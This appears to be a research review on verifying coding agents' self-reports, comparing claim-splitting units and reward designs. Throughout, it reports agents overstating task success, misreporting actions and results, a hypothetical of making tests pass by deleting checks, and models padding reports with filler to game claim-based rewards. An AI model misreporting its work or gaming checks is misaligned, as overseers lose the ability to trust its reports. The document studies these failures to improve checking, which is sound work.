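The form of the verb affects which of these parts a speaker asserts. "Harry was running a mile, but he gave up after two laps" is not contradictory, because a speaker who says "was running" asserts only the preparatory process. Similarly, "I was fixing the failing tests" doesn't imply that any of them pass. A speaker who uses the perfect, however, asserts that the consequent state still holds. Moens and Steedman note that "I have spilled my coffee" sounds odd once the speaker has wiped it up. An agent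 that writes "I have fixed the tests" is therefore telling the user that they pass now. The simple past is less explicit, but most readers of a final report will take "I fixed the tests" the same way.

"Fixed" also implies that the tests failed before and that the agent's work caused them to pass. The earlier failure is a presupposition, an assumption that remains when the sentence is negated. For example, "I didn't fix the failing tests" still implies that there were failing tests. The causal part matters when a test fails at random and then passes after an unrelated edit, because the agent has not fixed it. Van Valin, in *Achievements and Accomplishments*, traces this causal element to the linguist David Dowty, who in 1979 reanalyzed Vendler's accomplishments (verb phrases like "run a mile") as causative.

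Other wordings convey only some of this:

| Wording | Tests failed before | Agent acted | Tests pass now |
|---|---|---|---|
| I ran the tests | No | Yes | No |
| I edited the code under test | No | Yes | No |
| I tried to fix the failing tests | Yes | Yes | No |
| I fixed the failing tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The tests that were failing now pass | Yes | No | Yes |

"No" means the wording doesn't establish the point either way. An agent that fixed nothing can truthfully write any of the first three sentences, so an extractor must not rewrite "tried to fix" as "fixed", or "ran the tests" as "the tests pass".

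The checker can use the trace to check the first two columns. A test run from before the first edit shows the earlier failures, and the record of edits shows what the agent did. The last column depends on the environment state, so the checker should run the tests on the delivered files or find a test run in the trace that came after every relevant change. To check causation, the checker can undo the agent's edit in a copy of the project and see whether the tests fail again. This requires an extra test run, so it is probably worth doing only when there is reason for doubt.

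Checking only the result can miss a false report of how the agent achieved it. Davidson discusses a proposal by the philosopher Anthony Kenny to rewrite "The doctor removed the patient's appendix" as "The doctor brought it about that the patient has no appendix". Davidson replies that a doctor could bring that about by sending the patient to another surgeon, or by running the patient over with a car. Similarly, a coding agent can make failing tests pass by deleting the lines that check the output. If it then reported that it had "fixed" the problem, the environment state would show all the tests passing, and a checker would have to look at the edits to find that the report was wrong.

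### A template for the event unit

An event unit keeps one action together with the details needed to judge it. The table fills in the template's five slots for the running example.

| Slot | "I fixed the failing tests" | "I updated the docs" |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Fixed | Updated |
| Object | The tests that failed at the start | The README |
| Stated extent | All of them | The parts the change affects |
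| Result | They pass | They describe the current code |
| Version or moment | The files as delivered | The files as delivered |
| *What the checker finds* | *An edit to the code under test; three pass, one fails* | *An edit to the README; the text is correct* |
| *Verdict* | *Unsupported* | *Supported* |

The extent needs its own slot because it can change what kind of event the sentence describes. Rappaport Hovav (2006) asks what Vendler's classes are classes of, since the title "Verbs and Times" suggests single verbs. The object clearly matters too. "Ate apples" has no built-in end point, while "ate five apples" does. Similarly, "I fixed failing tests" is true once an agent has fixed a couple of them, but "I fixed the failing tests" requires all of them, so whether the example report is true depends on the word "the".

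The version or moment matters because ∃e requires only that some event fit the description. Davidson stresses that an action sentence doesn't pick out a particular event, so "I ran the tests" is true even if the agent ran them only once, an hour before its last edit. The logician E. J. Lemmon also pointed out that Davidson's analysis left out tense, and Davidson agreed. In a final report, the sensible default is to take a result as applying to the version the agent delivered, unless the report names another. For an act like "ran the tests", the extractor should record a moment only if the wording gives one, as in "I ran the tests after the last edit".

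Some slots will be empty. "I ran the tests" includes no result, so the extractor should leave that slot blank. Shortened sentences need more care. Itegulov and Lebedeva give the example "John quietly ate the cake last night. Mary did too", where the second event has the same manner and time as the first. If an agent writes "I ran the unit tests on the staging server and did the same for the integration tests", the second unit has to include the staging server.

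A connecting word can also add a claim. Moens and Steedman observe that "When my car broke down, the sun set" sounds strange because "when" suggests some connection between the two events beyond their timing. Similarly, "When I upgraded the library, the tests passed" suggests that the upgrade helped. Splitting the sentence into two units would lose this suggestion, so the extractor should record a single unit with the upgrade as the action and the passing tests as its result.

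Davidson's work also gives a reason not to count one act several times. A person who signs a check to settle a gambling debt is writing a name, writing a check and paying a debt, all in one action. "I patched the tokenizer, which fixed the crash" similarly describes one act in two ways, and fits in one unit with the patch as its action and the end of the crash as its result. Philosophers have no agreed test for when two descriptions refer to the same event. Davidson left open whether a man who catches a cold, swims the Hellespont and counts his blessings during exactly the same period takes part in one event or three. A splitting rule therefore needs its own convention, and a workable one is to start a new unit only for a further act or for a result that doesn't belong to an act already listed.

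The example report scores 1 out of 2 with event units, and would score the same if all four tests failed. VeriScore's split had the same weakness. Making the act and the result separate claims wouldn't remove it. The report would then have four claims (code edited, tests pass, README edited, README correct) and would score 3 out of 4 whether one test failed or all of them did. The two claims about edits would be true in almost any session, so they would mainly raise the score. It seems better to look up the act and the result separately but give one verdict, with the finding "three pass, one fails" next to it. One claim per test would avoid the weakness, but would require a rule for plurals.

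The next table compares the event unit with the finer splits. The counts are for "I fixed the failing tests and updated the docs".

| Unit | Count | Evidence needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic fact (FActScore) | 4 | Any passage that supports the short statement | True background facts make up for a false result |
| One claim per conjunct | 6 | A passage for each conjunct, and some way to tell that all of them concern the same event | Each claim is true, but of different events |
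| Event unit | 2 | The trace for the act and the environment state for the result | One verdict hides how much of the result is missing, or the extractor fills a slot with something the agent never asserted |

The event unit takes more work to check than the finer units because the checker has to consult two kinds of record and compare times. Human annotators already work in roughly this way. Yang and colleagues' annotators checked scope, conditions and state, which correspond closely to the slots for extent, result and moment.

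### Acts and results in agents' repairs

Nobody appears to have directly compared event units with atomic facts on agents' reports. But there is evidence that agents often carry out the right actions without getting the intended result. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) gave ten model configurations 20 tasks in which an agent must repair a fault in a running application while simulated traffic continues. Each task had a reference solution made up of a few specific actions. In 1,638 runs the agent carried out all of these actions, but only 966 of those runs passed the final checks. In 340 of the other 672, the only problem was that the service hadn't recovered. Sometimes a queue was still draining when the agent declared the work complete, but more often the damage from the original fault was still there.

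A checker that looked only at the trace could have accepted "I repaired the fault" in all 340 runs. The reverse case was rarer. Of 1,329 runs without the full set of reference actions, 73 passed, so a checker shouldn't require one particular repair method either. A checker also has to know whether a claim concerns the time of the act or the time of the result. The two can be far apart, as in a puzzle Davidson discusses, in which a poisoner's victim dies long after the poisoning.

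Agents also often overstated how much of the work they had done. On the twelve tasks with more than one fault, they carried out only part of the reference solution in 595 runs. They declared the work complete in 549 of those runs, but only 15 of the 595 passed.

Fu and colleagues also ran a small stress test in which they modified one task so that an outside process, which the agent couldn't reach, reintroduced a database fault about once per second. This meant no repair could last. The agent had to state at the end whether it had resolved the fault. In all 17 runs on the original task, the agent repaired the fault and correctly reported that it had. In 17 runs on the modified task, it reported the fault as resolved 11 times and as unresolved 6 times. Before each of the 11 false reports, the agent had made a test write to the database that happened to succeed in the short interval before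 the fault returned.

In Moens and Steedman's terms, a successful write is a momentary event, while "resolved" describes a state that continues, so the write is poor evidence that the fault is resolved. A split into small facts could easily give the agent credit for the repair command and the successful write, since both happened. An event unit covering the period from the repair to the end of the run would require the checker to test the database again later. Fu and colleagues did something similar, and their outcome checks rejected all 11 reports.

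The test that produced the 11 out of 17 used one model configuration on a task designed to be impossible, and Fu and colleagues present it as evidence about their verifier, so the figure should not be read as an error rate for agents. But short-lived repairs were also common in the main experiment. In 782 of the 1,948 failed runs, the agent's change was in place when the agent declared the work complete but did not survive a restart or the next time the fault was triggered.

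*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (Lei and Lei, 2026) looked at a different slot, the object. It examined announcements on a live platform where many AI agents work together, and found ten that claimed a specific code fix. For each one, it checked whether the stated file contained the protective code described, such as an input check, at the stated identifier (the named piece of code) and call site (the place that uses it). Six claims passed and four failed. All four failures came from announcements that gave both a file and a recognizable description of the fix, so a claim could include enough detail to be checked and still be inaccurate.

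Lei and Lei conclude that such claims can't be trusted without independent checks, but their breakdown of the failures supports a narrower conclusion. The protective code existed in all four cases. In two it was in a different file from the one named, and in one it was in a file with the right name but in another directory. In the fourth, they could not reproduce their own negative verdict. These look mostly like errors about location. Recording which slot failed, instead of giving a single "unsupported" verdict, would distinguish them from fixes that nobody made.

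The study is weak evidence about AI agents in general. It covers ten claims on one system, and that system's own operators checked them. The paper discloses that its human author operates the account that made the announcements. Another of the study's checks also seems to have the order of events backwards. It required the file to have been last modified no earlier than the announcement, so a fix finished before it was announced would fail.

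Lei and Lei inspected only the code and did not run it. Their check can confirm that someone added a safeguard, but not that the safeguard works. It also can't distinguish an agent that edited the wrong file from one that edited the right file and then named the wrong one. They point out that this would take the commit history or observation of the running system. For a coding agent with a complete trace, the record of edits would normally show which file the agent changed.

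## Claims that are too coarse: how true work hides a false part

When a coding agent makes a false claim about its work, much of that work is often real. Yang and colleagues found genuine edits, passing tests and successful pushes alongside false statements about what the work had achieved. If a single coarse claim covers both the real work and the false statement, a checker can give them only one verdict.

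### False claims in coding agents' reports

Yang and colleagues drew their data from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents that includes the agents' tool calls. They started with 1,221 annotations that Tang, Chen and colleagues had labeled as inaccurate self-reporting in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026). They kept a case only if the user had challenged a claim about the work and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error. This left 395 claims. They couldn't tell from the records what had happened in 56 of these, so they analyzed the other 339.

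Two of the researchers independently sorted these claims into four categories with eleven subtypes. Their agreement averaged 0.757 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

| Category | Claims | Subtypes, with number of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | Completeness (110), behavior under some condition (71), intermediate results taken as proof that something works (56) |
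| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | Outcomes of checks (21), actions taken (13), quantities (11) |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | Unsupported causes (25), incorrect rules (17) |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | Wrong object (13), wrong version (12), wrong source (3) |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one category.

In the largest category, the false part can be in different places. A claim that a set of items is complete can be false because at least one item is missing. A claim about behavior can be false because the behavior fails under a condition the claim was meant to include. For example, one agent raised a service's default limit from 100 to 20,000 search results and told the user to search again to see all the serious findings. The default had changed, but the search page still requested 100 results at a time.

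In the third subtype, the agent draws a conclusion that its test doesn't support. One agent tested a plugin in isolation with a simulated client, saw it start in 19 milliseconds, and reported that it should start normally. The plugin hung as soon as the user tried it in the real application. A splitting rule must therefore be able to separate items, conditions and outcomes. Cutting sentences at "and" would not have helped in either example.

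These percentages describe errors that a user noticed and an agent conceded. Errors that nobody noticed may be distributed differently. The sessions also come from public repositories whose developers chose to publish their logs, so they exclude private company code. Tang and colleagues note that their own annotations also miss any problem that a developer fixed without complaining.

### Three cases and the splits that would have exposed them

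In the first case, an agent was asked to add tooltips, the small explanations that appear next to a control, and reported "7 locations updated". One of the seven was a button on a chart. The agent had written a shared tooltip component and imported it into the chart's code, but had never placed it on the button.

As a single claim, "7 locations updated" is false. Splitting it into one claim per location would have isolated the error at the button and, if the other six were right, given a score of 6 out of 7. The wording also matters. "The agent updated the chart's code" is true because of the import, so the claim has to be that the tooltip appears on the button.

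The second case involved a pull request, a proposed change that a project's owners can review and merge. The agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done." But it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy of the project, so the pull request hadn't received the work.

"Done" is one word, so there is no text to split. Turning the agent's actions into claims wouldn't have helped either. The agent had merged the changes, run the tests and pushed a branch, so all three claims would be true, but none would mention the pull request. The extractor has to use the user's request to expand "Done" into a claim such as "the pull request contains the merged changes", which a checker can test by looking at the pull request's latest commit.

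Without such a claim, the user noticed the problem only because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent then tried another push that didn't change the pull request before it found the right repository. In the cases Yang and colleagues traced, dealing with a false claim took a median of three further user messages and 5.57 minutes of recorded agent time. The means were 4.29 messages and 12.71 minutes.

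In the third case, the task was to let users choose a domain from a dropdown list. The agent updated a form and the server code behind it, the project built successfully, and the agent reported "All changes are in place." But the same page had separate inline controls for adding and editing entries, which still used plain text fields.

Checking a separate claim for each control would have exposed this, but only if the list of controls was complete. An extractor that built its list from the agent's edits would have found the form and the server code, and the claims about both would have been true. The extractor needed to build its list from the user's request and the page itself, whereas in the tooltip case the agent's own list was enough.

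Splitting the agent's words more finely would have exposed the false part in only one of the three cases. The other two required information about what the user had asked for. Giving an extractor this information, like giving it the trace, could lead it to add claims the agent never made, so it seems safest to expand words like "Done" only into requirements that the user stated or that the task clearly includes.

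### One claim in five, more than one report in three

To estimate how common false claims are, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions, regardless of whether anyone had complained. They took one report from each session where they could and kept 435. One researcher annotated the claims and another verified the annotations. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim; 62 contained one, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more.

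We can calculate the share of unfaithful claims from FaithDetector's results. Yang and colleagues compared FaithDetector with a baseline that used the same model, GPT-6 Astra, and the same records, but received only a general request to find unfaithful claims in the report. In the table, precision is the share of flagged claims that were unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that the method flagged. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims.

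| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Precision on unfaithful claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Recall on unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 2.24% | 4.17% |

Let U be the number of unfaithful claims among the 2,356 in this test. FaithDetector caught 0.8698U of them. Its precision of 90.93% means that it also raised

0.8698U × (1/0.9093 − 1) ≈ 0.0868U

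false alarms. It wrongly flagged 2.24% of the faithful claims, so the number of false alarms is also 0.0224 × (2,356 − U). Setting the two expressions equal gives a U of about 483, and the whole number that reproduces the published percentages is 484. FaithDetector caught 421 of these and missed 63, and it raised 42 false alarms.

The derived rate of unfaithful claims is 20.5%, while 37.24% of reports were unfaithful. The two samples differ slightly because the claim rate comes from the detector test, which left out claims the annotators couldn't settle and reports the methods couldn't process, leaving 409 reports.

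The two rates also show that unfaithful claims were concentrated in a minority of reports. If they had been spread at random, about 73% of reports of average length would have contained at least one. Subtracting the claims in reports with only one or two unfaithful claims from the total of 484 leaves an average of about six for each report with three or more. A single verdict on the whole report doesn't distinguish a report with six unfaithful claims from a report with one wrong number.

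FaithDetector checked claims one at a time, but it also received guidance based on the eleven subtypes. Yang and colleagues did not test these two differences separately, so either or both could explain its lead over the baseline. The annotators had fixed the list of claims in advance, and the scoring recorded only whether each method flagged each claim, so the 93.06% doesn't measure how well FaithDetector splits a report.

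One of its successes does show how small a false part can be. An agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down. The list did load more entries, but only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught the difference, while the baseline found no clear problem in the summary.

### What larger units can and cannot detect

Other studies of agents' claims have used larger units. The table compares three sizes and the headline rates they produce.

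| Unit | Headline rate | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim (Yang and colleagues) | 20.5% of claims (derived) | Which part of the report is wrong, even if the task succeeded | Something important that the agent left out |
| The whole final report (*AgentSWE*) | 9 of 61 reports contradicted by the records | Whether the account as a whole misleads, including by omission if the rule covers it | How much of the report is wrong |
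| One completion signal per attempt (Advani) | 35.6% of failed attempts on one benchmark | False claims of success, at large scale | Any false claim about a successful task, or which part of a failed one was true |

*AgentSWE* examined 61 final reports, 42 from agents that had built a new agent and 19 from agents that had tried to improve an existing one. The records contradicted six reports in the first group and three in the second. All nine were among the 40 reports that claimed completion. The other 21 reported partial completion or failure.

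*AgentSWE* counted a report only if the records contradicted it, while Yang and colleagues' annotators also counted claims that went beyond the evidence. The tasks and models were different too, so the lower rate in *AgentSWE* (15%, compared with 37%) isn't evidence of improvement.

The nine reports also contained very different errors. Qwen3.6 said its web-research agent was complete and all the citations resolved, one round after receiving feedback that none matched. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two test tasks had scored zero in every round, although its own records showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. Both errors count the same if each report gets a single label.

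The DeepSeek report also left out four tasks whose scores had dropped in the delivered version. Checking its claims one at a time could not reveal this, because it made no claim about those tasks. Someone judging the report as a whole can ask whether it omits anything the user needs to know.

Another count in *AgentSWE* shows how much a rate can depend on the unit. The benchmark examined claims made by existing software agents after a coding agent had modified them. It tested each modified agent on six cases and counted it as overclaiming if the records contradicted its claims in any of them. By this rule, 13 of 33 agents (39%) overclaimed. But if each of the 13 did so in only one case, the rate would be 13 of 198 test runs, or 6.6%. The published figures don't show where the true rate per run lies between 6.6% and 39%.

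Advani used the largest unit, the whole attempt. On tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, a program passes an attempt only if the final database matches the specification. Of 9,876 attempts by eight model families, 1,730 failed. Advani searched the closing messages of the failed attempts for phrases such as "has been processed" and "I am unable to", and identified 616 false successes (35.6% of failures, but only 6.2% of all attempts), 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous messages.

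On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, agents record success or failure in a database field. Older models recorded success in 75.8% of 1,879 failed attempts. The figure excludes two agent designs that always recorded success when they finished, and attempts that stopped without recording anything. Because the signal is a database entry, the result doesn't depend on interpreting the agent's wording.

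Both benchmarks score a task as all or nothing, so an agent's true report of partial work can be mislabeled. Suppose a customer asks for a seat change and a refund, and the agent completes only the seat change. If the agent writes in its closing message that the seat change "has been processed" and doesn't mention the refund, the phrase search will label the attempt a false success, although the statement is true. If the agent adds that the refund failed, the search will probably label the message ambiguous. Such errors can't be very common among the clear labels, because human readers confirmed 92 of the 100 false successes they checked. But checking claims separately would help most with the 361 ambiguous messages, which made up a fifth of all failures.

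The method also assumes that a successful attempt contains no false claim of success. This assumption is reasonable for measuring false success, but it hides smaller errors. In one of the coding sessions, an agent created four files correctly and then reported that the number of pending tasks had risen from 6 to 14, when the correct total was 10.

A single signal can also be wrong in the other direction, when an agent reports failure after succeeding. *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that write code to control robots, records this as an "underclaim". The three configurations it compares most closely overclaimed on 15.0%, 26.8% and 34.2% of their failed attempts. The benchmark counts missing claims separately, because an agent that runs out of budget may never report anything.

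### Lenient and strict verdicts on a mixed claim

When a claim has both true and false parts, its verdict depends on the checker's rule, and some rules are deliberately lenient. *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (2026) instructs its checker not to "demand perfection" of compound claims, so a side clause that can't be verified doesn't override a supported main claim. *CIPO* (2026), a study of how agents choose tools, counts partly completed tasks as successes in its main results and records the stricter rate separately.

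Leniency can make sense when the side clause is unimportant. But a lenient checker could take "Done" to be mainly about the merge and the 225 passing tests, and treat the destination as a detail, even though the destination was the reason for the task.

Checkers can also be lenient without being told to be. Advani asked five language models to judge whether agents had completed their tasks, using five different prompts. Advani scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge ranks a random false success as more suspicious than a random real success, so guessing would score 0.5. No combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65. The best score stayed at 0.576 when the judges went through five criteria first. Removing the agent's closing message raised it to 0.640.

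The judges were older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may do better. Still, the checklist result suggests that telling a checker to consider the parts may not be enough if it has to return only one answer for the whole.

A lenient checker is more harmful in training, because the model earns full reward for the false part. Smyth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that something similar may already explain why agents overclaim. If a model always finishes the easy tasks it trains on, the reward never distinguishes finishing from saying that it has finished. On harder tasks, finishing takes more effort, but saying so is as easy as before.

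Strict rules avoid rewarding the false part. In *VeriTrail* (2025), annotators mark a claim as refuted if the source articles refute any part of it. *ElementCheck* (2026) instructs a checker to return "support" only if the evidence supports everything in the claim. Under either rule, "7 locations updated" correctly fails. But it would also fail if the agent had added no tooltips at all, and the verdict doesn't identify the chart button as the place to look.

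In training, the lack of credit for partial improvement would often matter because 100 of the 162 affected reports in Yang and colleagues' sample contained more than one unfaithful claim. If every report a model produces for a difficult task contains at least one false claim, all the reports would score 0, and comparing them would give GRPO no training signal.

One option is to add a label between "supported" and "unsupported". *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews, uses "partially supported" when a reviewer writes that a method outperforms all baselines but the paper shows that it outperforms most of them. The tooltip claim fits this label. But the label alone doesn't show which location lacks a tooltip, and it would apply whether one tooltip was missing or six.

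Checkers may also fail to use a middle label. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested judges on 150 fact-checking claims for which the evidence was mixed. The prompt defined a "conflicting" verdict and gave three examples of it. Four individual models still returned a plain "supports" or "refutes" for 21.3% to 48.0% of the claims. When Xu asked two of these models separately whether the evidence was mixed, they recognized the conflict in about two thirds of the cases they had got wrong.

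These rates may not carry over to agent reports, because mixed evidence about one statement is not quite the same as a statement with true and false parts. But they suggest that a checker can detect a problem and still leave it out of its final verdict.

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) adds a safeguard outside the model, a program that accepts "supported" only if the judge also reports that the evidence covers what the claim asserts. For "Done", the judge would at least have to consider whether the evidence covered delivery to the pull request. But the program relies on the judge's own report of coverage, so a judge that overlooks the destination could still pass the claim.

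### When a coarse unit is the better choice

The best evidence for coarse units comes from training models to write accurate prose. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave each answer a reward of 1 if a checker found no contradiction between the answer and retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. They compared this with a reward based on VeriScore. The table shows results for the model Qwen3-8B. The first two rows give the share of claims or answers that were wrong, and the third a score for general answer quality.

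| | Before training | VeriScore reward | Whole-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong short answers | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| Answer quality (AlpacaEval) | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |

With the whole-answer reward, the system also processed two to four times as many answers in the same time, because it checked each answer in one pass.

The whole-answer reward is also hard to inflate with filler claims. An extra true statement can't raise a score that is already 1, and it can't raise the score of an answer that contains an error. Models trained on VeriScore, by contrast, could raise their scores by adding irrelevant facts or replacing details with general statements that were trivially true. With the whole-answer reward, the average number of claims in a biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, mostly because the model made fewer wrong claims.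 The number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

The two rewards differed in more than claim size. VeriScore gives partial credit and requires support for each claim, while the whole-answer reward is all or nothing and looks only for contradictions. Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried having the same checker rate whole answers from 0 to 10, and the model learned to exploit the checker's preference for certain styles. Judging whole answers was therefore not enough to prevent gaming. The researchers' case for coarse rewards also relied on a finer unit, because they measured the wrong claims in long answers by splitting those answers into small facts.

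Checking only for contradictions would be riskier for agent reports. When the agent wrote that its plugin should start normally, nothing in its records contradicted the claim, but it had never tried the plugin in the real application. A whole-report reward would need to penalize unsupported claims as well, as the annotators in the study of coding sessions did.

Coarse units also suit some decisions. A developer usually has to accept or reject a pull request as a whole, and one false claim about a security check may be reason enough to reject it. Not every false claim should lead to rejection, though. The work may still be usable if the report miscounts a to-do list, but not if it describes a fix that never reached the pull request. An all-or-nothing verdict scores both reports the same unless the checker first separates out the claims that matter to the decision. Yang and colleagues recommend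 checking most carefully the claims that determine what developers accept, merge, deploy or build upon.

An all-or-nothing reward can also teach a model to say too little. In the prose experiments, the model began to write very short, uninformative answers when Chen, Asai and colleagues weakened the penalty for drifting from the original model. An agent could similarly write "I made some changes to the project" and score 1 every time. Yang and colleagues make the same point about the tooltip case, where withdrawing the whole claim would remove the error but also hide the agent's progress. They propose testing rewards on overstated, accurate and over-hedged reports of the same work.

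## Claims that are too fine: inflated counts and distorted rewards

Splitting a report further can expose a false part that a coarse claim hides, but it also changes how much each part of the report counts toward the score. If the score is the share of claims that are true, the weight of the tests relative to the docs depends only on how many claims the extractor makes from each. A model in training can exploit this by adding a few true sentences, which is easier than correcting a false one.

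### How the number of claims sets the weights

Suppose a report describes several actions, and the extractor makes nᵢ claims from action i, of which a share pᵢ are true. The score is then

score = Σ nᵢpᵢ / Σ nᵢ

so each action has a weight proportional to its number of claims. With one claim per test in the running example, the tests carry 4/5 of the score and the docs 1/5. The table shows three ways in which "I fixed the failing tests and updated the docs" could be false.

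| What is wrong | Score with one claim per action | Score with one claim per test, plus the docs |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four tests still fails | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| All four tests still fail | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| The tests pass, but the docs are out of date | 0.5 | 0.8 |

In the last column, an outdated README lowers the agent's score by exactly as much as one failing test. That weighting may be reasonable, but it results from the number of tests, not from anyone's decision. With twenty failing tests, the docs would account for 1/21 of the score, and a false statement about them would lower it by less than 0.05, even if the docs contained the instructions for restoring a backup.

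Filler claims distort the score in another way. An agent could add that it opened the README, listed the project's files and read the test settings, all of which the trace would confirm. If S of a report's T claims are true, one more true claim changes the score by

(S + 1)/(T + 1) − S/T = (T − S) / (T(T + 1))

The numerator, T − S, is the number of false claims, so filler raises the score of any report that contains a false claim and doesn't change the score of one that is entirely true. For example, adding k filler claims to a report with one true claim and one false one gives a score of (1 + k)/(2 + k).

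| Filler claims (k) | Score | Gain from correcting the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 18 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The last column may matter more for training than the score. With eight filler claims added, a model gains only a fifth as much from correcting its one false statement as it would without them.

Replacing the average with a sum doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each true claim adds 1 and each false claim subtracts 1. Correcting a false claim then always raises the score by 2, however much filler surrounds it, which is an improvement over averaging. But each filler claim also adds 1, without limit, so two of them offset the 2 points lost by making a claim false. Finer splitting has the same effect. The false report in the running example scores 0 when split into two claims and 6 when split into eight, while an honest report split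 into two claims scores only 2.

The smoothed precision term that Chen and colleagues used, S/(T + 1), also favors long lists. An honest report scores 2/3 when split into two claims and 8/9 when split into eight. The false report scores 7/9 when split into eight, higher than the honest report's score with two. The plain share, S/T, at least never ranks a report with a false claim above one without.

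These comparisons assume that an extractor might split two reports differently, which happens often. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* scored the same answers twice, fewer than half produced the same list of claims both times. If a GRPO group contains two copies of the false report, and the extractor makes two claims from one and five from the other, the copies score 0.5 and 0.8. The first is then 0.15 below the average and the second 0.15 above it.

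When two identical texts get different rewards, they push the model in opposite directions and the effects cancel out. When two reports describe the same facts in different words, the effects don't cancel, and the model learns to prefer one wording for no good reason. Random differences in reward average out over many groups and mainly slow learning down, but systematic ones, such as those caused by splitting lists into extra claims, don't average out.

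### One weight per event, fixed before splitting

Part of the distortion disappears if the scorer fixes the weights first. It lists the events in the report, gives event i a weight wᵢ so that the weights add up to 1, and only then splits the events into parts. An event earns its weight only if all its parts are true:

R = Σᵢ wᵢ · (tᵢ₁ × tᵢ₂ × … )

Here tᵢⱼ is 1 if part j of event i is true and 0 if it is false.

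Splitting a part further then leaves R unchanged. Suppose the extractor replaces a part c with several smaller parts that are together equivalent to c. If c is true, all the smaller parts are true and their product is 1. If c is false, at least one of them is false and their product is 0. In both cases the product equals c's value, so the event's product and R stay the same. The same holds for every later split.

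In the running example, the tests and the docs each get a weight of 1/2. Whether the extractor makes one, four or five claims about the tests, at least one is false, so the tests contribute nothing. The docs contribute their full 1/2, and the report scores 0.5 every time. Filler inside an event has no effect either, because it only multiplies the event's score by 1.

The proof holds only if the smaller parts together mean exactly what the original claim meant. If the parts no longer have to describe the same event, they can all be true even though the event in the original claim never happened, as with the agent that fixed a typo and moved the failing tests. If the extractor invents a part, a true claim can fail. The proof also assumes correct verdicts, but errors build up as the number of checks grows.

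The rule has two costs. One is that, as with event units, three repaired tests earn no more than none. Giving each event the share of its parts that are true would restore partial credit, but it would also let some of the distortion back in:

| Split of the tests | Score if one test fails | Score if all four fail |
|---|---|---|
| One claim per test | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| The five small facts about the tests | 0.9 | 0.9 |

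The small facts inflate the score again, though now only within the half that belongs to the tests.

The rule also doesn't stop an agent from raising its score by reporting extra events. If every event in the report gets an equal weight, an agent can add k trivial events ("I opened the README") and score (1 + k)/(2 + k) as before. The scorer could instead take the weights from the user's request, with half for the tests, half for the docs and nothing for anything else. But then a false claim about something else, such as "I also replaced the leaked password", wouldn't lower the agent's score.

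### How far padding raises real scores

Padding has large effects on real text. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (*CORE*, 2024) asked a GPT-3.5 model to state an obviously true fact about the footballer Adil Rami and repeat it in different words. It wrote that Rami is a professional football player, is part of a football squad and plays in a football league.

They then trained two models to write biographies like this. They wrote uninformative and repetitive examples for five people by hand, had Mistral-7B produce more, and fine-tuned Mistral-7B and the much weaker GPT-2 on the results. The table shows the share of supported claims, with and without a filter they designed.

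| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 could score 82.2% despite having little information about anyone. Repetition raised its score less, probably because a model must produce at least one true fact before it can repeat it. Splitting more finely, into single properties and relations, did not prevent the inflation. Uninformative biographies still raised Mistral's score from 53.9% to 75.9%.

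Another of their experiments is closer to the case of an agent padding a report that contains a false claim. They falsified about half of the supported facts in normal biographies, then appended uninformative or repetitive sentences. Without the filter, adding enough of these sentences made the falsified biographies score higher than the originals, which never happened with the filter.

The filter works between splitting and checking. It chooses the set of claims with the greatest total weight, subject to two conditions. A required share of the chosen claims must follow from the sentences they came from, and no chosen claim may imply another. The weight of a claim c is

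w(c) = −log P(c | trivial claims)

where the trivial claims are statements true of almost anyone, such as "this person exists" or "this person breathes". A model estimates the probability of c given these. A claim that is nearly certain has a weight close to 0, while a specific and surprising one has a large weight. The checker then sees only the chosen claims.

The formula also determines when the filter keeps a claim whole. If c₁ divides into c₂ and c₃, the filter prefers the whole when

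P(c₁) < P(c₂) × P(c₃)

The filter keeps a sentence whole when its parts are less likely to be true together than they would be if they were independent. Jiang and colleagues give the example "The coin landed on heads and tails." Split into two claims, it would score 1/2, but kept whole it scores 0, so a model can't get credit by listing every possible answer.

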